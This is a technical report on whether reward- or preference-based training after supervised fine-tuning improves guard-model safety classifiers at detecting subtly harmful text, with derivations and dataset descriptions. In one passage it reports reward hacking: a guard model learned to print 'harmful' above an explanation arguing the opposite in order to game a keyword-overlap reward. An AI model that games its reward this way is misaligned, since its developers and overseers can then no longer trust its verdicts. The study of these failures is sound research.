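# Reinforcement learning from human feedback after supervised fine-tuning in safety classifiers

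## How safety classifiers are trained, and what a second stage adds

A safety classifier decides whether a piece of text breaks a written safety policy. Companies use these classifiers to screen what users type to chatbots and what the chatbots answer, and to screen posts and accounts on social networks. Many current classifiers are language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A language model trained for this job, rather than to converse or complete tasks for users, is called a guard model. Some products use guard models on both the chatbot's input and its output. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains that an input guard stops misuse before the main model uses any computing power on it, and an output guard catches harmful answers to requests that looked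 innocent.

Developers usually train a guard model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT): they show it labelled examples and adjust its parameters until it reproduces the labels. Judging by the descriptions in *ExpGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, which are baselines in much of the literature, are all fine-tuned or instruction-tuned models of this kind. Some developers add a second stage, which trains the model with rewards or preferences that mark some of its outputs as better than others. The best-known method for this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn raw language models into usable assistants. It is still unclear whether RLHF helps classifiers as much, especially in detecting harm that the wording hides. Loose terminology makes this harder to answer, because much of the published work trains guard models with rewards but has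 no person compare two outputs.

### What goes in and what comes out

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described the first of Meta's guard models and set a pattern that later ones follow. The input has four parts: a list of policy categories with plain descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the conversation, and the required output format. The output is the word "safe" or "unsafe", and "unsafe" is followed by the codes of the violated categories. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is labeled safe, but the reply is labeled unsafe under the criminal planning category.

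The policy belongs in the input because the same text can be acceptable in one place and harmful in another. *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a guard model with 3 billion parameters, contrasts a tool for cybersecurity research with a platform for mental health support. Its model receives a yes/no question about the content ("Does this content promote violence?") and computes a score from the raw values $z$ that the network gives to the two possible answers:

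$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

A score of 0.5 or more counts as a violation. Llama Guard's score also comes from the probability of its first output token. An operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold without retraining the classifier.

Both of these models give the label first. Other guard models write out their reasoning before giving a label. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does this, applying a policy that the developer supplies at run time. Reasoning takes extra computing and time on every message. OpenAI acknowledges this in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* but considers the tradeoff worthwhile in some cases.

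Reasoning first also does something awkward to the score. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study from Meta, write the output as a reasoning trace $r$, a label and a probability for that label. By the time the model reaches the label, the trace has usually given the answer away, so the probability sits close to 0 or close to 1 even on hard cases. What an operator wants is the probability of a violation given the input $q$ alone, which averages over all the traces that the model might have written:

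$$P(y\mid q)=\sum_{r}P(y\mid r,q)\,P(r\mid q)$$

Liu and colleagues approximate the sum by sampling several traces and averaging their scores. This works, but it requires running the guard several times per message.

### The supervised stage

For a guard model that gives a label and then an explanation, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, write an SFT loss that comes, for each training example, to

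$$-\log\pi_\theta(\ell\mid x)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(e_t\mid x,\ell,e_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\ell$ the stored label, $e_1$ to $e_T$ the tokens of a stored explanation, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the model assigns with its current parameters $\theta$. Training lowers the average of this quantity over all examples. For a label-only guard, the second term disappears, leaving ordinary cross-entropy. An example then contributes about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, but 2.3 if that probability is 0.1, so confidently wrong predictions have the largest effect on training.

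If the classifier is trained to write an explanation as well as a verdict, a sixty-token explanation adds sixty terms to the SFT loss, while the verdict adds only one. A good part of the training can therefore go into copying a style of argument. During SFT the model also always continues from the reference text, so it is never graded on an explanation it wrote itself.

The labels can come from a small team or from public datasets. Inan and colleagues had Meta's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weak points) label 13,997 prompts and responses, and trained on three quarters of them. *Shieldstral* uses about 54.1 million samples, mostly from public datasets, that remained after a language model checked the labels and the developers removed the samples where it disagreed. Many of the samples pair one text with two questions, so that a remark about setting a house on fire gets "yes"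 for violence and "no" for a neighbouring category. This is a supervised way to teach fine policy distinctions, so evidence for a second stage has to show an improvement over supervised training of this quality, not just over a weak baseline.

Huang and colleagues give a practical reason for adding a second stage after SFT. As they enlarged their SFT set, the model became more likely to label inputs harmful, so its accuracy rose on harmful inputs and fell on harmless ones, while the average hardly changed.

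### The RLHF sequence

The classic recipe comes from work on assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, sets it out in three steps. Contractors first wrote model answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs (two outputs for one input, one of them marked as better). The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a copy of the language model that returns a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$ for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$. Its loss falls as the preferred output $y_w$ scores further above the rejected output $y_l$:

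$$\mathcal{L}_{R}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, so the difference between two rewards stands for the odds that a person prefers one output to the other. In the last step the model writes its own answers to new prompts, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score well:

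$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the model can drift toward outputs that are missing from the reward model's training data and receive scores that are too high. The method relies less on human labels than its name suggests. Its three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, and the last set had no human labels. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which limits how accurately any reward model could have learned their preferences.

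InstructGPT is an assistant, and most of the literature on RLHF and safety is about training assistants to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This report is about the separate classifier used alongside the assistant. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a cost model trained on harmlessness comparisons and safe/unsafe labels, and treats a response as safe when its cost is zero or less. That cost model is effectively a safety classifier. However, it learns from a supervised loss and stays frozen while reinforcement learning changes the assistant, so the results don't show how reinforcement learning affects a classifier.

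### DPO and GRPO

Training a reward model and then sampling against it is laborious, and studies of guard models mostly use one of two shorter routes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above and solved it on paper. In the solution, the reward of an output equals $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the trained model makes it than a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does (normally the SFT model), plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so that quantity cancels. With $h(y)$ for the log of the probability ratio between the trained model and the reference model, what remains is a loss on the pairs themselves:

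$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Each training step makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one, with the largest effect on pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. For a guard model, the pair might be two verdicts on the same message, each with an explanation. If the outputs are just two labels, what the formula reduces to is a theoretical question.

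Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the sampling. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical problems. For each input the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts, each rollout $o_i$ gets a reward $R_i$, and training compares it with its own group. In the form that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\right],\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

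The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the rollout's probability under the current model with its probability when the model produced it, and clipping keeps any one update small. The advantage, $A_i$, determines whether training reinforces or discourages a verdict, and how strongly. Suppose a guard model judges one message eight times, and six verdicts match the stored label and earn 1, while two earn 0. The six get an advantage of about 0.58 each and the two about −1.73, so training mildly reinforces the common correct verdict and strongly discourages the rare wrong one. If all eight agree, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, only the KL term can still change the model. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) therefore limits its GRPO stage to inputs on which the SFT model's sampled verdicts disagree.

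Differences between implementations matter when comparing results. Huang and colleagues subtract the group's average without dividing by the spread, and penalise drift from the SFT checkpoint. Liu and colleagues set the weight of this penalty, $\beta$, to zero because they found that their moderation models did better without it.

*DeepSeekMath* also compares training methods by where their outputs come from and how those outputs are weighted, which shows what a second stage changes. SFT takes its outputs from a fixed dataset and gives every token in them the same weight. DPO, as that paper ran it, samples its pairs once from the SFT model. GRPO samples from the current model throughout training and can give an output negative weight. A guard model under GRPO is therefore trained on its own mistakes, including bad arguments that no annotator would have thought to write down. This is the best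 general reason to expect a second stage to help, at least for guard models that reason, but it applies even without human feedback.

### Whose judgement is the reward?

Human comparisons are human feedback in the strict sense. A person looks at two outputs for the same input and marks the better one.

Whether a reward model's scores count as human feedback depends on the data it learned from. InstructGPT's reward model learned from people's rankings, so its scores also count as human feedback in the strict sense. In *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison of methods, the reward model learned from a rule that checked whether the answer was right, without any human preferences.

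When human labels are used as rewards, a person has already judged the message, usually long before training, and a program checks whether the guard model's verdict matches. OpenAI says it trained its internal Safety Reasoner this way, using reinforcement fine-tuning on policy labelling and rewarding the model for mirroring correct human judgements. Liu and colleagues use a label reward as one part of their mix of rewards. This is human feedback only in a loose sense, because nobody has looked at what the guard model wrote. The same labels could also have been used for SFT, so the stage adds no new human information, though it may make better use of the existing labels. If the labels came from a language model, the reward is not human feedback even in this loose sense.

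The verdict of an AI judge is AI feedback. Rafailov and colleagues, describing earlier work of this type, say that people contribute only a written rubric for the judging model. Huang and colleagues first rewarded keyword overlap with a reference answer, but their guard model learned to print "harmful" above an explanation that argued for harmless. They switched to a judge that gives a reward only if the output contains exactly one valid label, the label matches the stored one, and the explanation fits both the label and a reference explanation written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. The reward therefore depends on existing labels for the verdict and on AI models for everything else. This is not RLHF in the strict sense, and broadening the loose sense to include it would leave the term with little meaning.

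A single study can mix these signals. The rubric score of Liu and colleagues comes from an AI judge in some setups and from human annotations in others. A model can also draw on a human preference dataset without being trained on the preferences. Inan and colleagues took Llama Guard's prompts from such a dataset, but they kept only the first message of each conversation and trained the model purely with supervised learning.

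### Harm that the wording hides

A nuanced harmful input is one whose harm depends on implication, context, disguise or a fine policy distinction rather than explicit wording. Any competent classifier can easily flag a message that asks outright for a bomb recipe. It is harder to flag the comment "Better start locking the shed" under a photograph of a family that has just moved into the street, because the comment contains no offensive word and the reader has to infer the slur on the family's background.

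Some requests for instructions are disguised as fiction, such as "Write a scene in which a retired locksmith teaches his nephew, step by step, to open a neighbour's front door." The verdict on these depends on how usable the steps would be. With a dual-use question such as "How can I see every device connected to a Wi-Fi network?", the text alone may not settle the verdict. A householder checking for intruders and a man watching his former partner would type the same sentence, so the policy has to set which risk counts for more.

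"What's the best way to shoot a wedding in poor light?" sounds dangerous but is harmless. Tests of nuanced harm need prompts like this because a classifier that flags every grim or ambiguous phrase would catch all the harm in the test but be useless in a product. XSTest, a public test set, checks for this over-blocking with 250 safe prompts full of alarming words, alongside 200 unsafe ones. Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-safeguard a policy that makes the same distinction, separating requests for harmful help from benign mentions of sensitive topics.

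### Counting the errors

Take an invented test of 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and one guard model at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 285 | 615 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 31.7% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 5.0% |
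| 0.8 | 63 | 37 | 7 | 893 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.8% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 80 out of 125 at a threshold of 0.5. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags, 80 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, and drops sharply if either is poor. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that the guard flags, 45 out of 900. Some papers report its complement, specificity, which is 95% here.

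Each row shows the same model at a different threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increases F1 from 0.71 to 0.74, but the guard misses 17 more harmful messages. So if a study reports only F1 before and after a second stage of training, readers can't tell whether the classifier got better at distinguishing harmful messages from harmless ones or just flags more or fewer messages.

Two measures cover a range of thresholds. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC or PRAUC) comes from plotting precision against recall at every threshold and measuring the area beneath the curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random scores would get about 0.1 in this test, the share of harmful messages. Recall at 90% precision (R@P90) is the share of harmful messages the guard catches when 90% of its flags are correct, which suits a platform that can tolerate one wrong flag in ten. In this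 test it is 0.63. Both measures need graded scores. A guard that reasons first and then gives scores clustered near 0 and 1 leaves the operator few thresholds to choose from, and its R@P90 can be very low even though most of its verdicts are right.

The mix of harmful and harmless messages in the test set matters as much as the threshold. If the same guard runs at a threshold of 0.5 on 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision rises to 0.94 and its F1 to 0.86. ToxicChat, a test set of real chatbot traffic, is about 7% toxic, while 44% of XSTest is unsafe, so F1 scores on the two aren't comparable. Results also depend on the kind of harmless text in the test set. *RSafe* (2025) cites an F1 of 0.939, an AUPRC of 0.985 and a false-alarm rate of 4% for Llama Guard 3 on internal English benchmarks. On Huang and colleagues' own test set, Llama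 Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 43% of the harmless inputs, which include garbled text and questions that no chatbot could answer honestly.

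## What theory predicts for a classifier

We can work out by hand how a second training stage affects a guard model that outputs one of two labels. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the correct label, and let $z$ be its logit margin, the raw score of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. Then $p=\sigma(z)$, and training alters the verdict by changing $z$.

### Confident mistakes

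SFT maximises $\log p$. A label reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one has the expected value $p$, so reinforcement learning maximises $p$ itself. The gradients on the margin are

$$\frac{d}{dz}\log p=1-p,\qquad \frac{d}{dz}\,p=p(1-p)$$

Both gradients push the model toward the correct label, but the label reward gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by $p$, the probability the model gives that label. If the model gives a wrong verdict 98% probability, $p$ is 0.02, and the gradients are 0.98 under SFT and 0.0196 under the label reward. At even odds they are 0.5 and 0.25. Reward training therefore changes the model mostly through messages near even odds and corrects confident errors slowly. In a safety classifier, those errors include disguised harm that the model has learned to let through.

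The difference adds up over a training run. With small gradient steps on a single message, raising $p$ from 0.02 to 0.5 takes about 5 units of training under SFT and about 57 under the label reward. Starting from 0.001, it takes about 8 units under SFT and about 1,000 under the label reward.

*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives cross-entropy from the reward objective by taking a logarithm, on the grounds that this doesn't change the best solution. That is true if the model can give every stored label a probability of 1, but the two objectives may still need different amounts of training to reach that solution.

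Experiments on ordinary classifiers support the prediction. *Planning to Learn* (Osband, 2026) derives the same two gradients and compares them on image classifiers, where the reward gradient can be computed exactly, without sampling, because the labels are known. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories, reward training reached an expected accuracy of 4.2%, against 62% for cross-entropy at the same learning rate. This is a harsh test because an untrained network starts with $p$ near 0.001. On handwritten digits, which have only ten classes, reward training worked but made more errors than cross-entropy. A guard model with two labels should be closer to the digit case.

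In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran experiments closer to a second stage, in which a model has to unlearn an answer. They first trained small models, including a language model that graded how similar two sentences were, on several randomly chosen labels per example. They then gave each example a single correct label, which for some examples was not one of the earlier ones. The reward was 1 for the right label and −1 for any other. Even with exact gradients, again, reinforcement learning could not correct the examples with new labels in a reasonable time, while SFT corrected them quickly. The paper proves that, in a simplified linear setting, the time needed grows at least as fast as $1/s^2$ under reinforcement learning, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward, but only as $\ln(1/s)$ under SFT. Raising the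 learning rate doesn't help, because examples the model gets confidently wrong still contribute the same small share of each update.

Reward training makes only small updates on confident errors, which can be an advantage when the labels are bad. If an annotator mislabelled a message, the answer counted as an error is actually correct, and SFT pushes the model strongly away from it. Osband flipped a share of the digit labels at random and found that at noise levels of 20% and above, reward training made fewer errors on clean test data than cross-entropy did.

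Osband's own method starts close to cross-entropy and moves toward the reward gradient as training nears its end. It improved ImageNet accuracy over cross-entropy by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points at a constant learning rate, and by about 0.6 points when the learning rate decayed on a standard schedule. On the digits, a plain late switch from cross-entropy to reward did about as well. This approach offers the best theoretical case for following SFT with a label reward on the same bare labels. But it works by putting little weight on examples that the remaining training can't fix, so a guard model trained this way could become more accurate on average and still miss the nuanced harmful inputs that the second stage was added to catch.

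Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, find a similar tradeoff in language models. They fine-tuned models on written solutions, maximising either $p$ or the usual $\log p$ for each token. Maximising $p$ did much better in mathematics, which the models knew well from pretraining. One 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.5 on five benchmarks, against 22.7 with $\log p$. The two objectives tied on medical reasoning, and $\log p$ did better on puzzles of a kind absent from pretraining. By analogy, a label reward should suit familiar policy categories better than a new policy with unusual definitions, although the paper did not test a safety classifier. All these experiments trained on stored labels or reference solutions, not on comparisons between two outputs.

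### Groups of eight rollouts

GRPO changes these numbers because it estimates its gradient from a small group of sampled verdicts and divides by their spread. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the update for a model with two outcomes. If $k$ of $G$ sampled verdicts are correct, the update to the margin is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This is zero when all the verdicts agree, which happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. The last two columns below apply these formulas to groups of eight.

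| $p$ | SFT | Expected label reward | GRPO, on average | Chance that all eight agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.050 | 85% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 17% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 43% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.050 | 85% |

At $p=0.02$, all eight verdicts are wrong 85% of the time ($0.98^8$), and the model then learns nothing from the message on that pass. In most of the remaining cases, one verdict is right and the model gets a push of 0.33. The average push is 0.050, about two and a half times the plain reward gradient but only a twentieth of what SFT gives. Without the division by the spread, as in the version Huang and colleagues used for their guard model, the average falls to about 0.017. GRPO's average push is also the same for a message the model gets right 98% of the time as for one it gets wrong 98% of the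 time.

Larger groups help, but only up to a point. As the number of rollouts grows, GRPO's average push at $p=0.02$ approaches 0.14. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, explain the remaining gap by expanding the logarithm:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Each $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail. Ordinary reward training optimises only the first term, and the later terms matter most when success is rare. A corrected method divides by the number of correct rollouts instead of the total, which brings the update closer to the gradient of $\log p$ as the group of rollouts grows. On ImageNet, this method came close to cross-entropy once it had enough rollouts, while standard reward training made no real progress. For a guard that outputs only a label, the corrected method would use many rollouts to estimate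 a gradient that SFT computes exactly in one pass.

### DPO on a pair of labels

If the two outputs in a DPO pair are just "safe" and "unsafe", the preferred one is the stored label and the rejected one is the other. The quantity inside the DPO loss is then

$$h(y_w)-h(y_l)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}=z-z_0$$

where $z_0$ is the margin of the SFT model. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta(z-z_0))$. SFT on the same message uses $-\log\sigma(z)$. Both are logistic losses, the standard loss for a two-way classifier, and DPO only changes the starting point and the scale. The pair carries no more information than the label, since a program can write "unsafe is better than safe" for every message labelled unsafe without anyone comparing anything.

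*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader result of this kind. If the reward model and the trained model can represent the same set of reward functions, and optimisation is exact, then RLHF and DPO reach the same solution from the same preference data. If the reference model is left out, that solution is ordinary maximum likelihood on the preference pairs. Sampling from the model adds no information about what people prefer, and passing the data through a reward model can only lose some. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, so the two methods may still differ in practice, but the difference would have to come from easier optimisation, since the data is the same.

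The DPO loss also treats easy and hard messages alike at the start. Its push on the margin is

$$\beta\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z-z_0))\big]$$

and on the first step, when $z=z_0$, this is $\beta/2$ for every message. With $\beta=0.1$ it is 0.05 whether the SFT model gave the correct label a probability of 0.02 or 0.98. After SFT the model already gets most of its training messages right, so easy pairs supply most of the update. A developer who wants DPO to work on the difficult cases has to select them beforehand, as the training of the guard model GuardReasoner does.

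DPO on bare labels also rewards movement from the SFT model toward the correct label, regardless of how much movement a correct verdict requires. A message at $p=0.02$ needs its margin to rise by 3.9 to reach even odds, where the verdict changes from wrong to right. That rise reduces the push only from 0.050 to 0.040, and a message that was right from the start gets the same push after the same rise.

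A study of a text generator suggests what such a relative objective does inside a network. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic, training on 24,576 automatically generated pairs of toxic and harmless text rather than human comparisons. The model became less toxic, but its parameters barely changed. The components that promoted toxic words were still there, and the model had learned to avoid activating them. If guard models behave the same way, DPO would mostly change how they use distinctions they already represent, and would be less likely to teach them new ones. However, one study of a generator is not enough to show this, and a classifier has a different job.

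### Unequal rewards move the threshold

A developer can reward the two kinds of correct verdict differently. Suppose a correct flag earns $a$, a correct pass earns $b$, and errors earn nothing. For a message with a probability $\eta$ of being harmful, flagging earns $a\eta$ on average and passing earns $b(1-\eta)$. Flagging therefore pays when

$$\eta>\frac{b}{a+b}$$

With $a=1$ and $b=3$, the threshold is 0.75. If a message is 70% likely to be harmful, the expected reward is 0.7 for flagging it and 0.9 for letting it pass, so a guard trained on this reward learns to let it pass. With equal rewards, the threshold is 0.5.

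If a guard's scores are accurate probabilities, raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 produces the same verdicts as the 1:3 reward. A reward stage can therefore raise F1 just by moving the operating point, and ablations on public benchmarks have measured such shifts.

Reward training also makes the scores less useful for choosing a threshold later. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's score equals the true probability, so an SFT guard with enough data should score the 70% message at 0.7. Osband proves that expected accuracy is highest when all the probability is on the more likely label. Equal rewards would therefore push that message's score toward 1, and the 1:3 reward would push it toward 0. A KL penalty keeps the score from reaching 0 or 1, but Liu and colleagues trained without one. As scores move toward these extremes, R@P90 can fall even when the verdicts improve.

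In plain reward training, a larger reward $a$ for catching harm makes the model learn more from confident misses, but it also increases over-blocking. When the model gives a message known to be harmful a 2% chance of being harmful, the gradient is $0.0196a$, so matching SFT's 0.98 takes $a=50$. With $b=1$, that lowers the threshold to $1/51$, and the guard would flag anything with a 2% chance of being harmful. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a related limit for models that can succeed, fail or choose a fallback that earns partial reward. As the model becomes certain of any one outcome, the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the remaining probability.

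Standard GRPO cancels this asymmetry if the reward depends only on the verdict. Rollouts for a harmful message earn either $a$ or 0, and dividing by their standard deviation removes $a$. The same happens to $b$ on harmless messages. Setting the rewards at 1:3 would therefore produce the same training as setting them equal. To move the threshold, a developer would have to change the mix of harmful and harmless messages. Versions of GRPO without the division keep the asymmetry.

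### When the guard reasons first

The theory so far gives little reason to expect a second stage to improve detection of nuanced harm. The analysis changes when the model writes a reasoning trace $r$ before its verdict. The probability of the correct label is then a sum over the traces the model might write, $P(\ell\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(\ell\mid r,x)$, which Liu and colleagues approximate for their scores.

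SFT trains on one supplied trace, which may come from a different model, and raises only that trace's term. That term can be very small even if the model usually reaches the right verdict, because an argument can be worded in so many ways.

Reinforcement learning with a label reward makes the model's own traces more likely when they end in the correct label. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the average gradient over successful traces equals the gradient of $\log P(\ell\mid x)$, where $P(\ell\mid x)$ is a sum over all possible traces. Supervised learning would maximise this quantity directly if that sum could be computed. When the classifier outputs only a label, no such sum is needed, and reinforcement learning is a weaker substitute for cross-entropy. When the classifier writes a trace first, cross-entropy on the verdict can't be computed directly, so the practical alternative to reinforcement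 learning is to imitate example traces.

A guard that has to answer at once may give "unsafe" a probability of 0.02 for the comment "Better start locking the shed" under the photograph of the new neighbours. If it reasons first, and one trace in five connects the comment to who has just moved in and labels it a slur, then $p$ is 0.2, only 17% of groups of eight agree, and the average GRPO push is 0.34. Training can then reinforce the traces that include this implication. If no trace ever includes it, the comment remains as uninformative for training as before, so this kind of training can only strengthen an ability that the model already shows occasionally.

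Swamy and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from experiments on summarisation with preference data. They considered several explanations for why reinforcement learning works in practice and found the most support for a gap between generation and verification, meaning that it is easier to learn to recognise a good output than to learn to produce one. There is no such gap when the output is only a label, because checking whether "unsafe" is right for a message is the same task as classifying the message. Judging whether a written argument fits a policy may well be easier than writing the argument, though the paper did not test this on guard models.

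SFT still helps, because a model has to produce sound traces before reinforcement learning can strengthen them. On a question-answering dataset, Razin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when it followed a full SFT stage. After a much shorter SFT stage, with 1% of the inputs and 40% of the steps, it reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT. The reward was an automatic task metric.

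Most of the encouraging results for this kind of training come from mathematics, where unsound reasoning seldom produces the right answer. A classifier choosing between two labels will often be right despite unsound reasoning. Suppose that besides the one trace in five that interprets the shed comment correctly, another one in five calls it unsafe because "locking" suggests burglary. A reward based only on the label reinforces both equally, so half of the reinforced traces are wrong about why the comment is harmful. Harmless messages about locks in the training set would discourage the burglary reasoning, but only if the developers included enough of them.

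The model may also stop reasoning. When Liu and colleagues rewarded little besides the correct label, reasoning traces shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, often with nothing of substance before the verdict. A guard that does this is again close to a classifier that outputs only a label, so its gradients are weak.

Human comparisons could add information that the label lacks. When two traces both end in "unsafe", a person can prefer the one based on what the comment means over the one based on a single word. No program could derive that preference from the stored label, so the argument that pairs add no information doesn't apply here.

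## What human preference data a safety classifier needs

People can give a safety classifier feedback in five ways. They can label a message, grade its severity, compare two chatbot replies, compare two explanations of a verdict, or score an explanation against a rubric. A request for a scene in which a locksmith teaches his nephew, step by step, to open a neighbour's front door shows how these methods differ, because reasonable people could disagree about it.

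### One request, five kinds of feedback

If a rater reads a request alongside the policy and labels it unsafe, the developer learns the rater's judgment but not how borderline the request was or why she chose that label.

A severity grade records how bad the harm would be. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) defines three levels for a public dataset from Peking University. People can deal with minor harm themselves, moderate harm needs the police or another agency, and severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. A single burglary would probably count as moderate. A developer can use these grades to penalise a classifier more for missing a bomb plot than for missing an insult. The grades don't measure how sure the rater is, though. A rater can be certain that one message is a minor insult but unsure whether another is a terrorist's plan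 or a film script.

Suppose a rater compares two replies to a request for a scene in which an uncle teaches his nephew to pick a lock. In one, the uncle names each tool and describes every movement in order. In the other, the lock is opened off the page and the scene is about the nephew's nerves. The rater marks the second as less harmful. A model can learn from many such choices what makes a scene useful to a burglar, but the rater still hasn't decided whether the request should be allowed.

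To compare explanations, an annotator reads two outputs from the guard model that both label the same request "unsafe". In the first, the reason given is that the request is for a working method with its steps in the right order, and that the story around it wouldn't make the method less usable. In the second, the reason is that mentioning a neighbour's front door implies burglary. If the annotator prefers the first, a model that learns from that preference has a better basis for labelling "My neighbour locked herself out, who should she call?" as safe.

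For a rubric score, she checks whether a single explanation cites the right clause of the policy, deals with the fictional frame, considers how usable the steps would be, and avoids inventing anything about the user. The better explanation above might earn three points out of four because it never names a clause. Unlike a comparison, the rubric score shows the developer which part failed, but whoever wrote the rubric had to know in advance what matters.

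Published datasets in which people compare two explanations of a moderation verdict are hard to find. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment in which 454 crowdworkers moderated 30 posts, some with explanations. Ten posts were easy, ten carried a subtle stereotype that a trained classifier had missed, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. Explanations written by experts raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the subtle stereotypes and by 7.7 points on the harmless posts that looked toxic. Explanations by GPT-3.5 helped much less, and only 60% of those for the subtle stereotypes were right. When a GPT-3.5 explanation wrongly described a toxic post as harmless, 39.8% of the workers judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. Raters who compare explanations could be misled in the same way, so it would be prudent to have them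 label the message before they read any explanations.

### How PKU-SafeRLHF was collected

PKU-SafeRLHF, the successor to the same group's *BeaverTails* dataset (2023), has 44,600 prompts, 77.6% of them written by language models. For each harm category, the researchers gave the models sample prompts and safety guidelines, and asked for new prompts that would break at least one guideline at each of the three severity levels. Three small assistant models then answered the prompts, and a filter picked replies that differed from one another.

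In the first of three annotation steps, a team of about 28 annotators judged 265,000 question-and-answer pairs against 19 harm categories, including insults, drugs, cybercrime and animal abuse. A pair counted as safe only if it carried no risk in any category. For unsafe pairs, the annotators also recorded the categories and a severity grade. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, reports that 72.5% of the unsafe pairs were graded moderate, 13.5% minor and 14% severe. The categories overlap, with a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime.

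In the second step, annotators saw two replies to the same prompt and decided which was more helpful and, separately, which was less harmful. These judgements often conflict on dangerous questions, where an accurate, complete answer is both the most helpful and the most harmful. Annotators also gave a single overall preference so that other researchers could compare the two approaches. The dataset has 166,800 pairs.

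The third step was inspection. GPT-4 checked 20% of the labelled data, and a batch went back for new labels if fewer than 80% of the checked items passed. A human team then sampled 10% of the remaining data and researchers another 5% to 10%, both with a pass mark of 85%.

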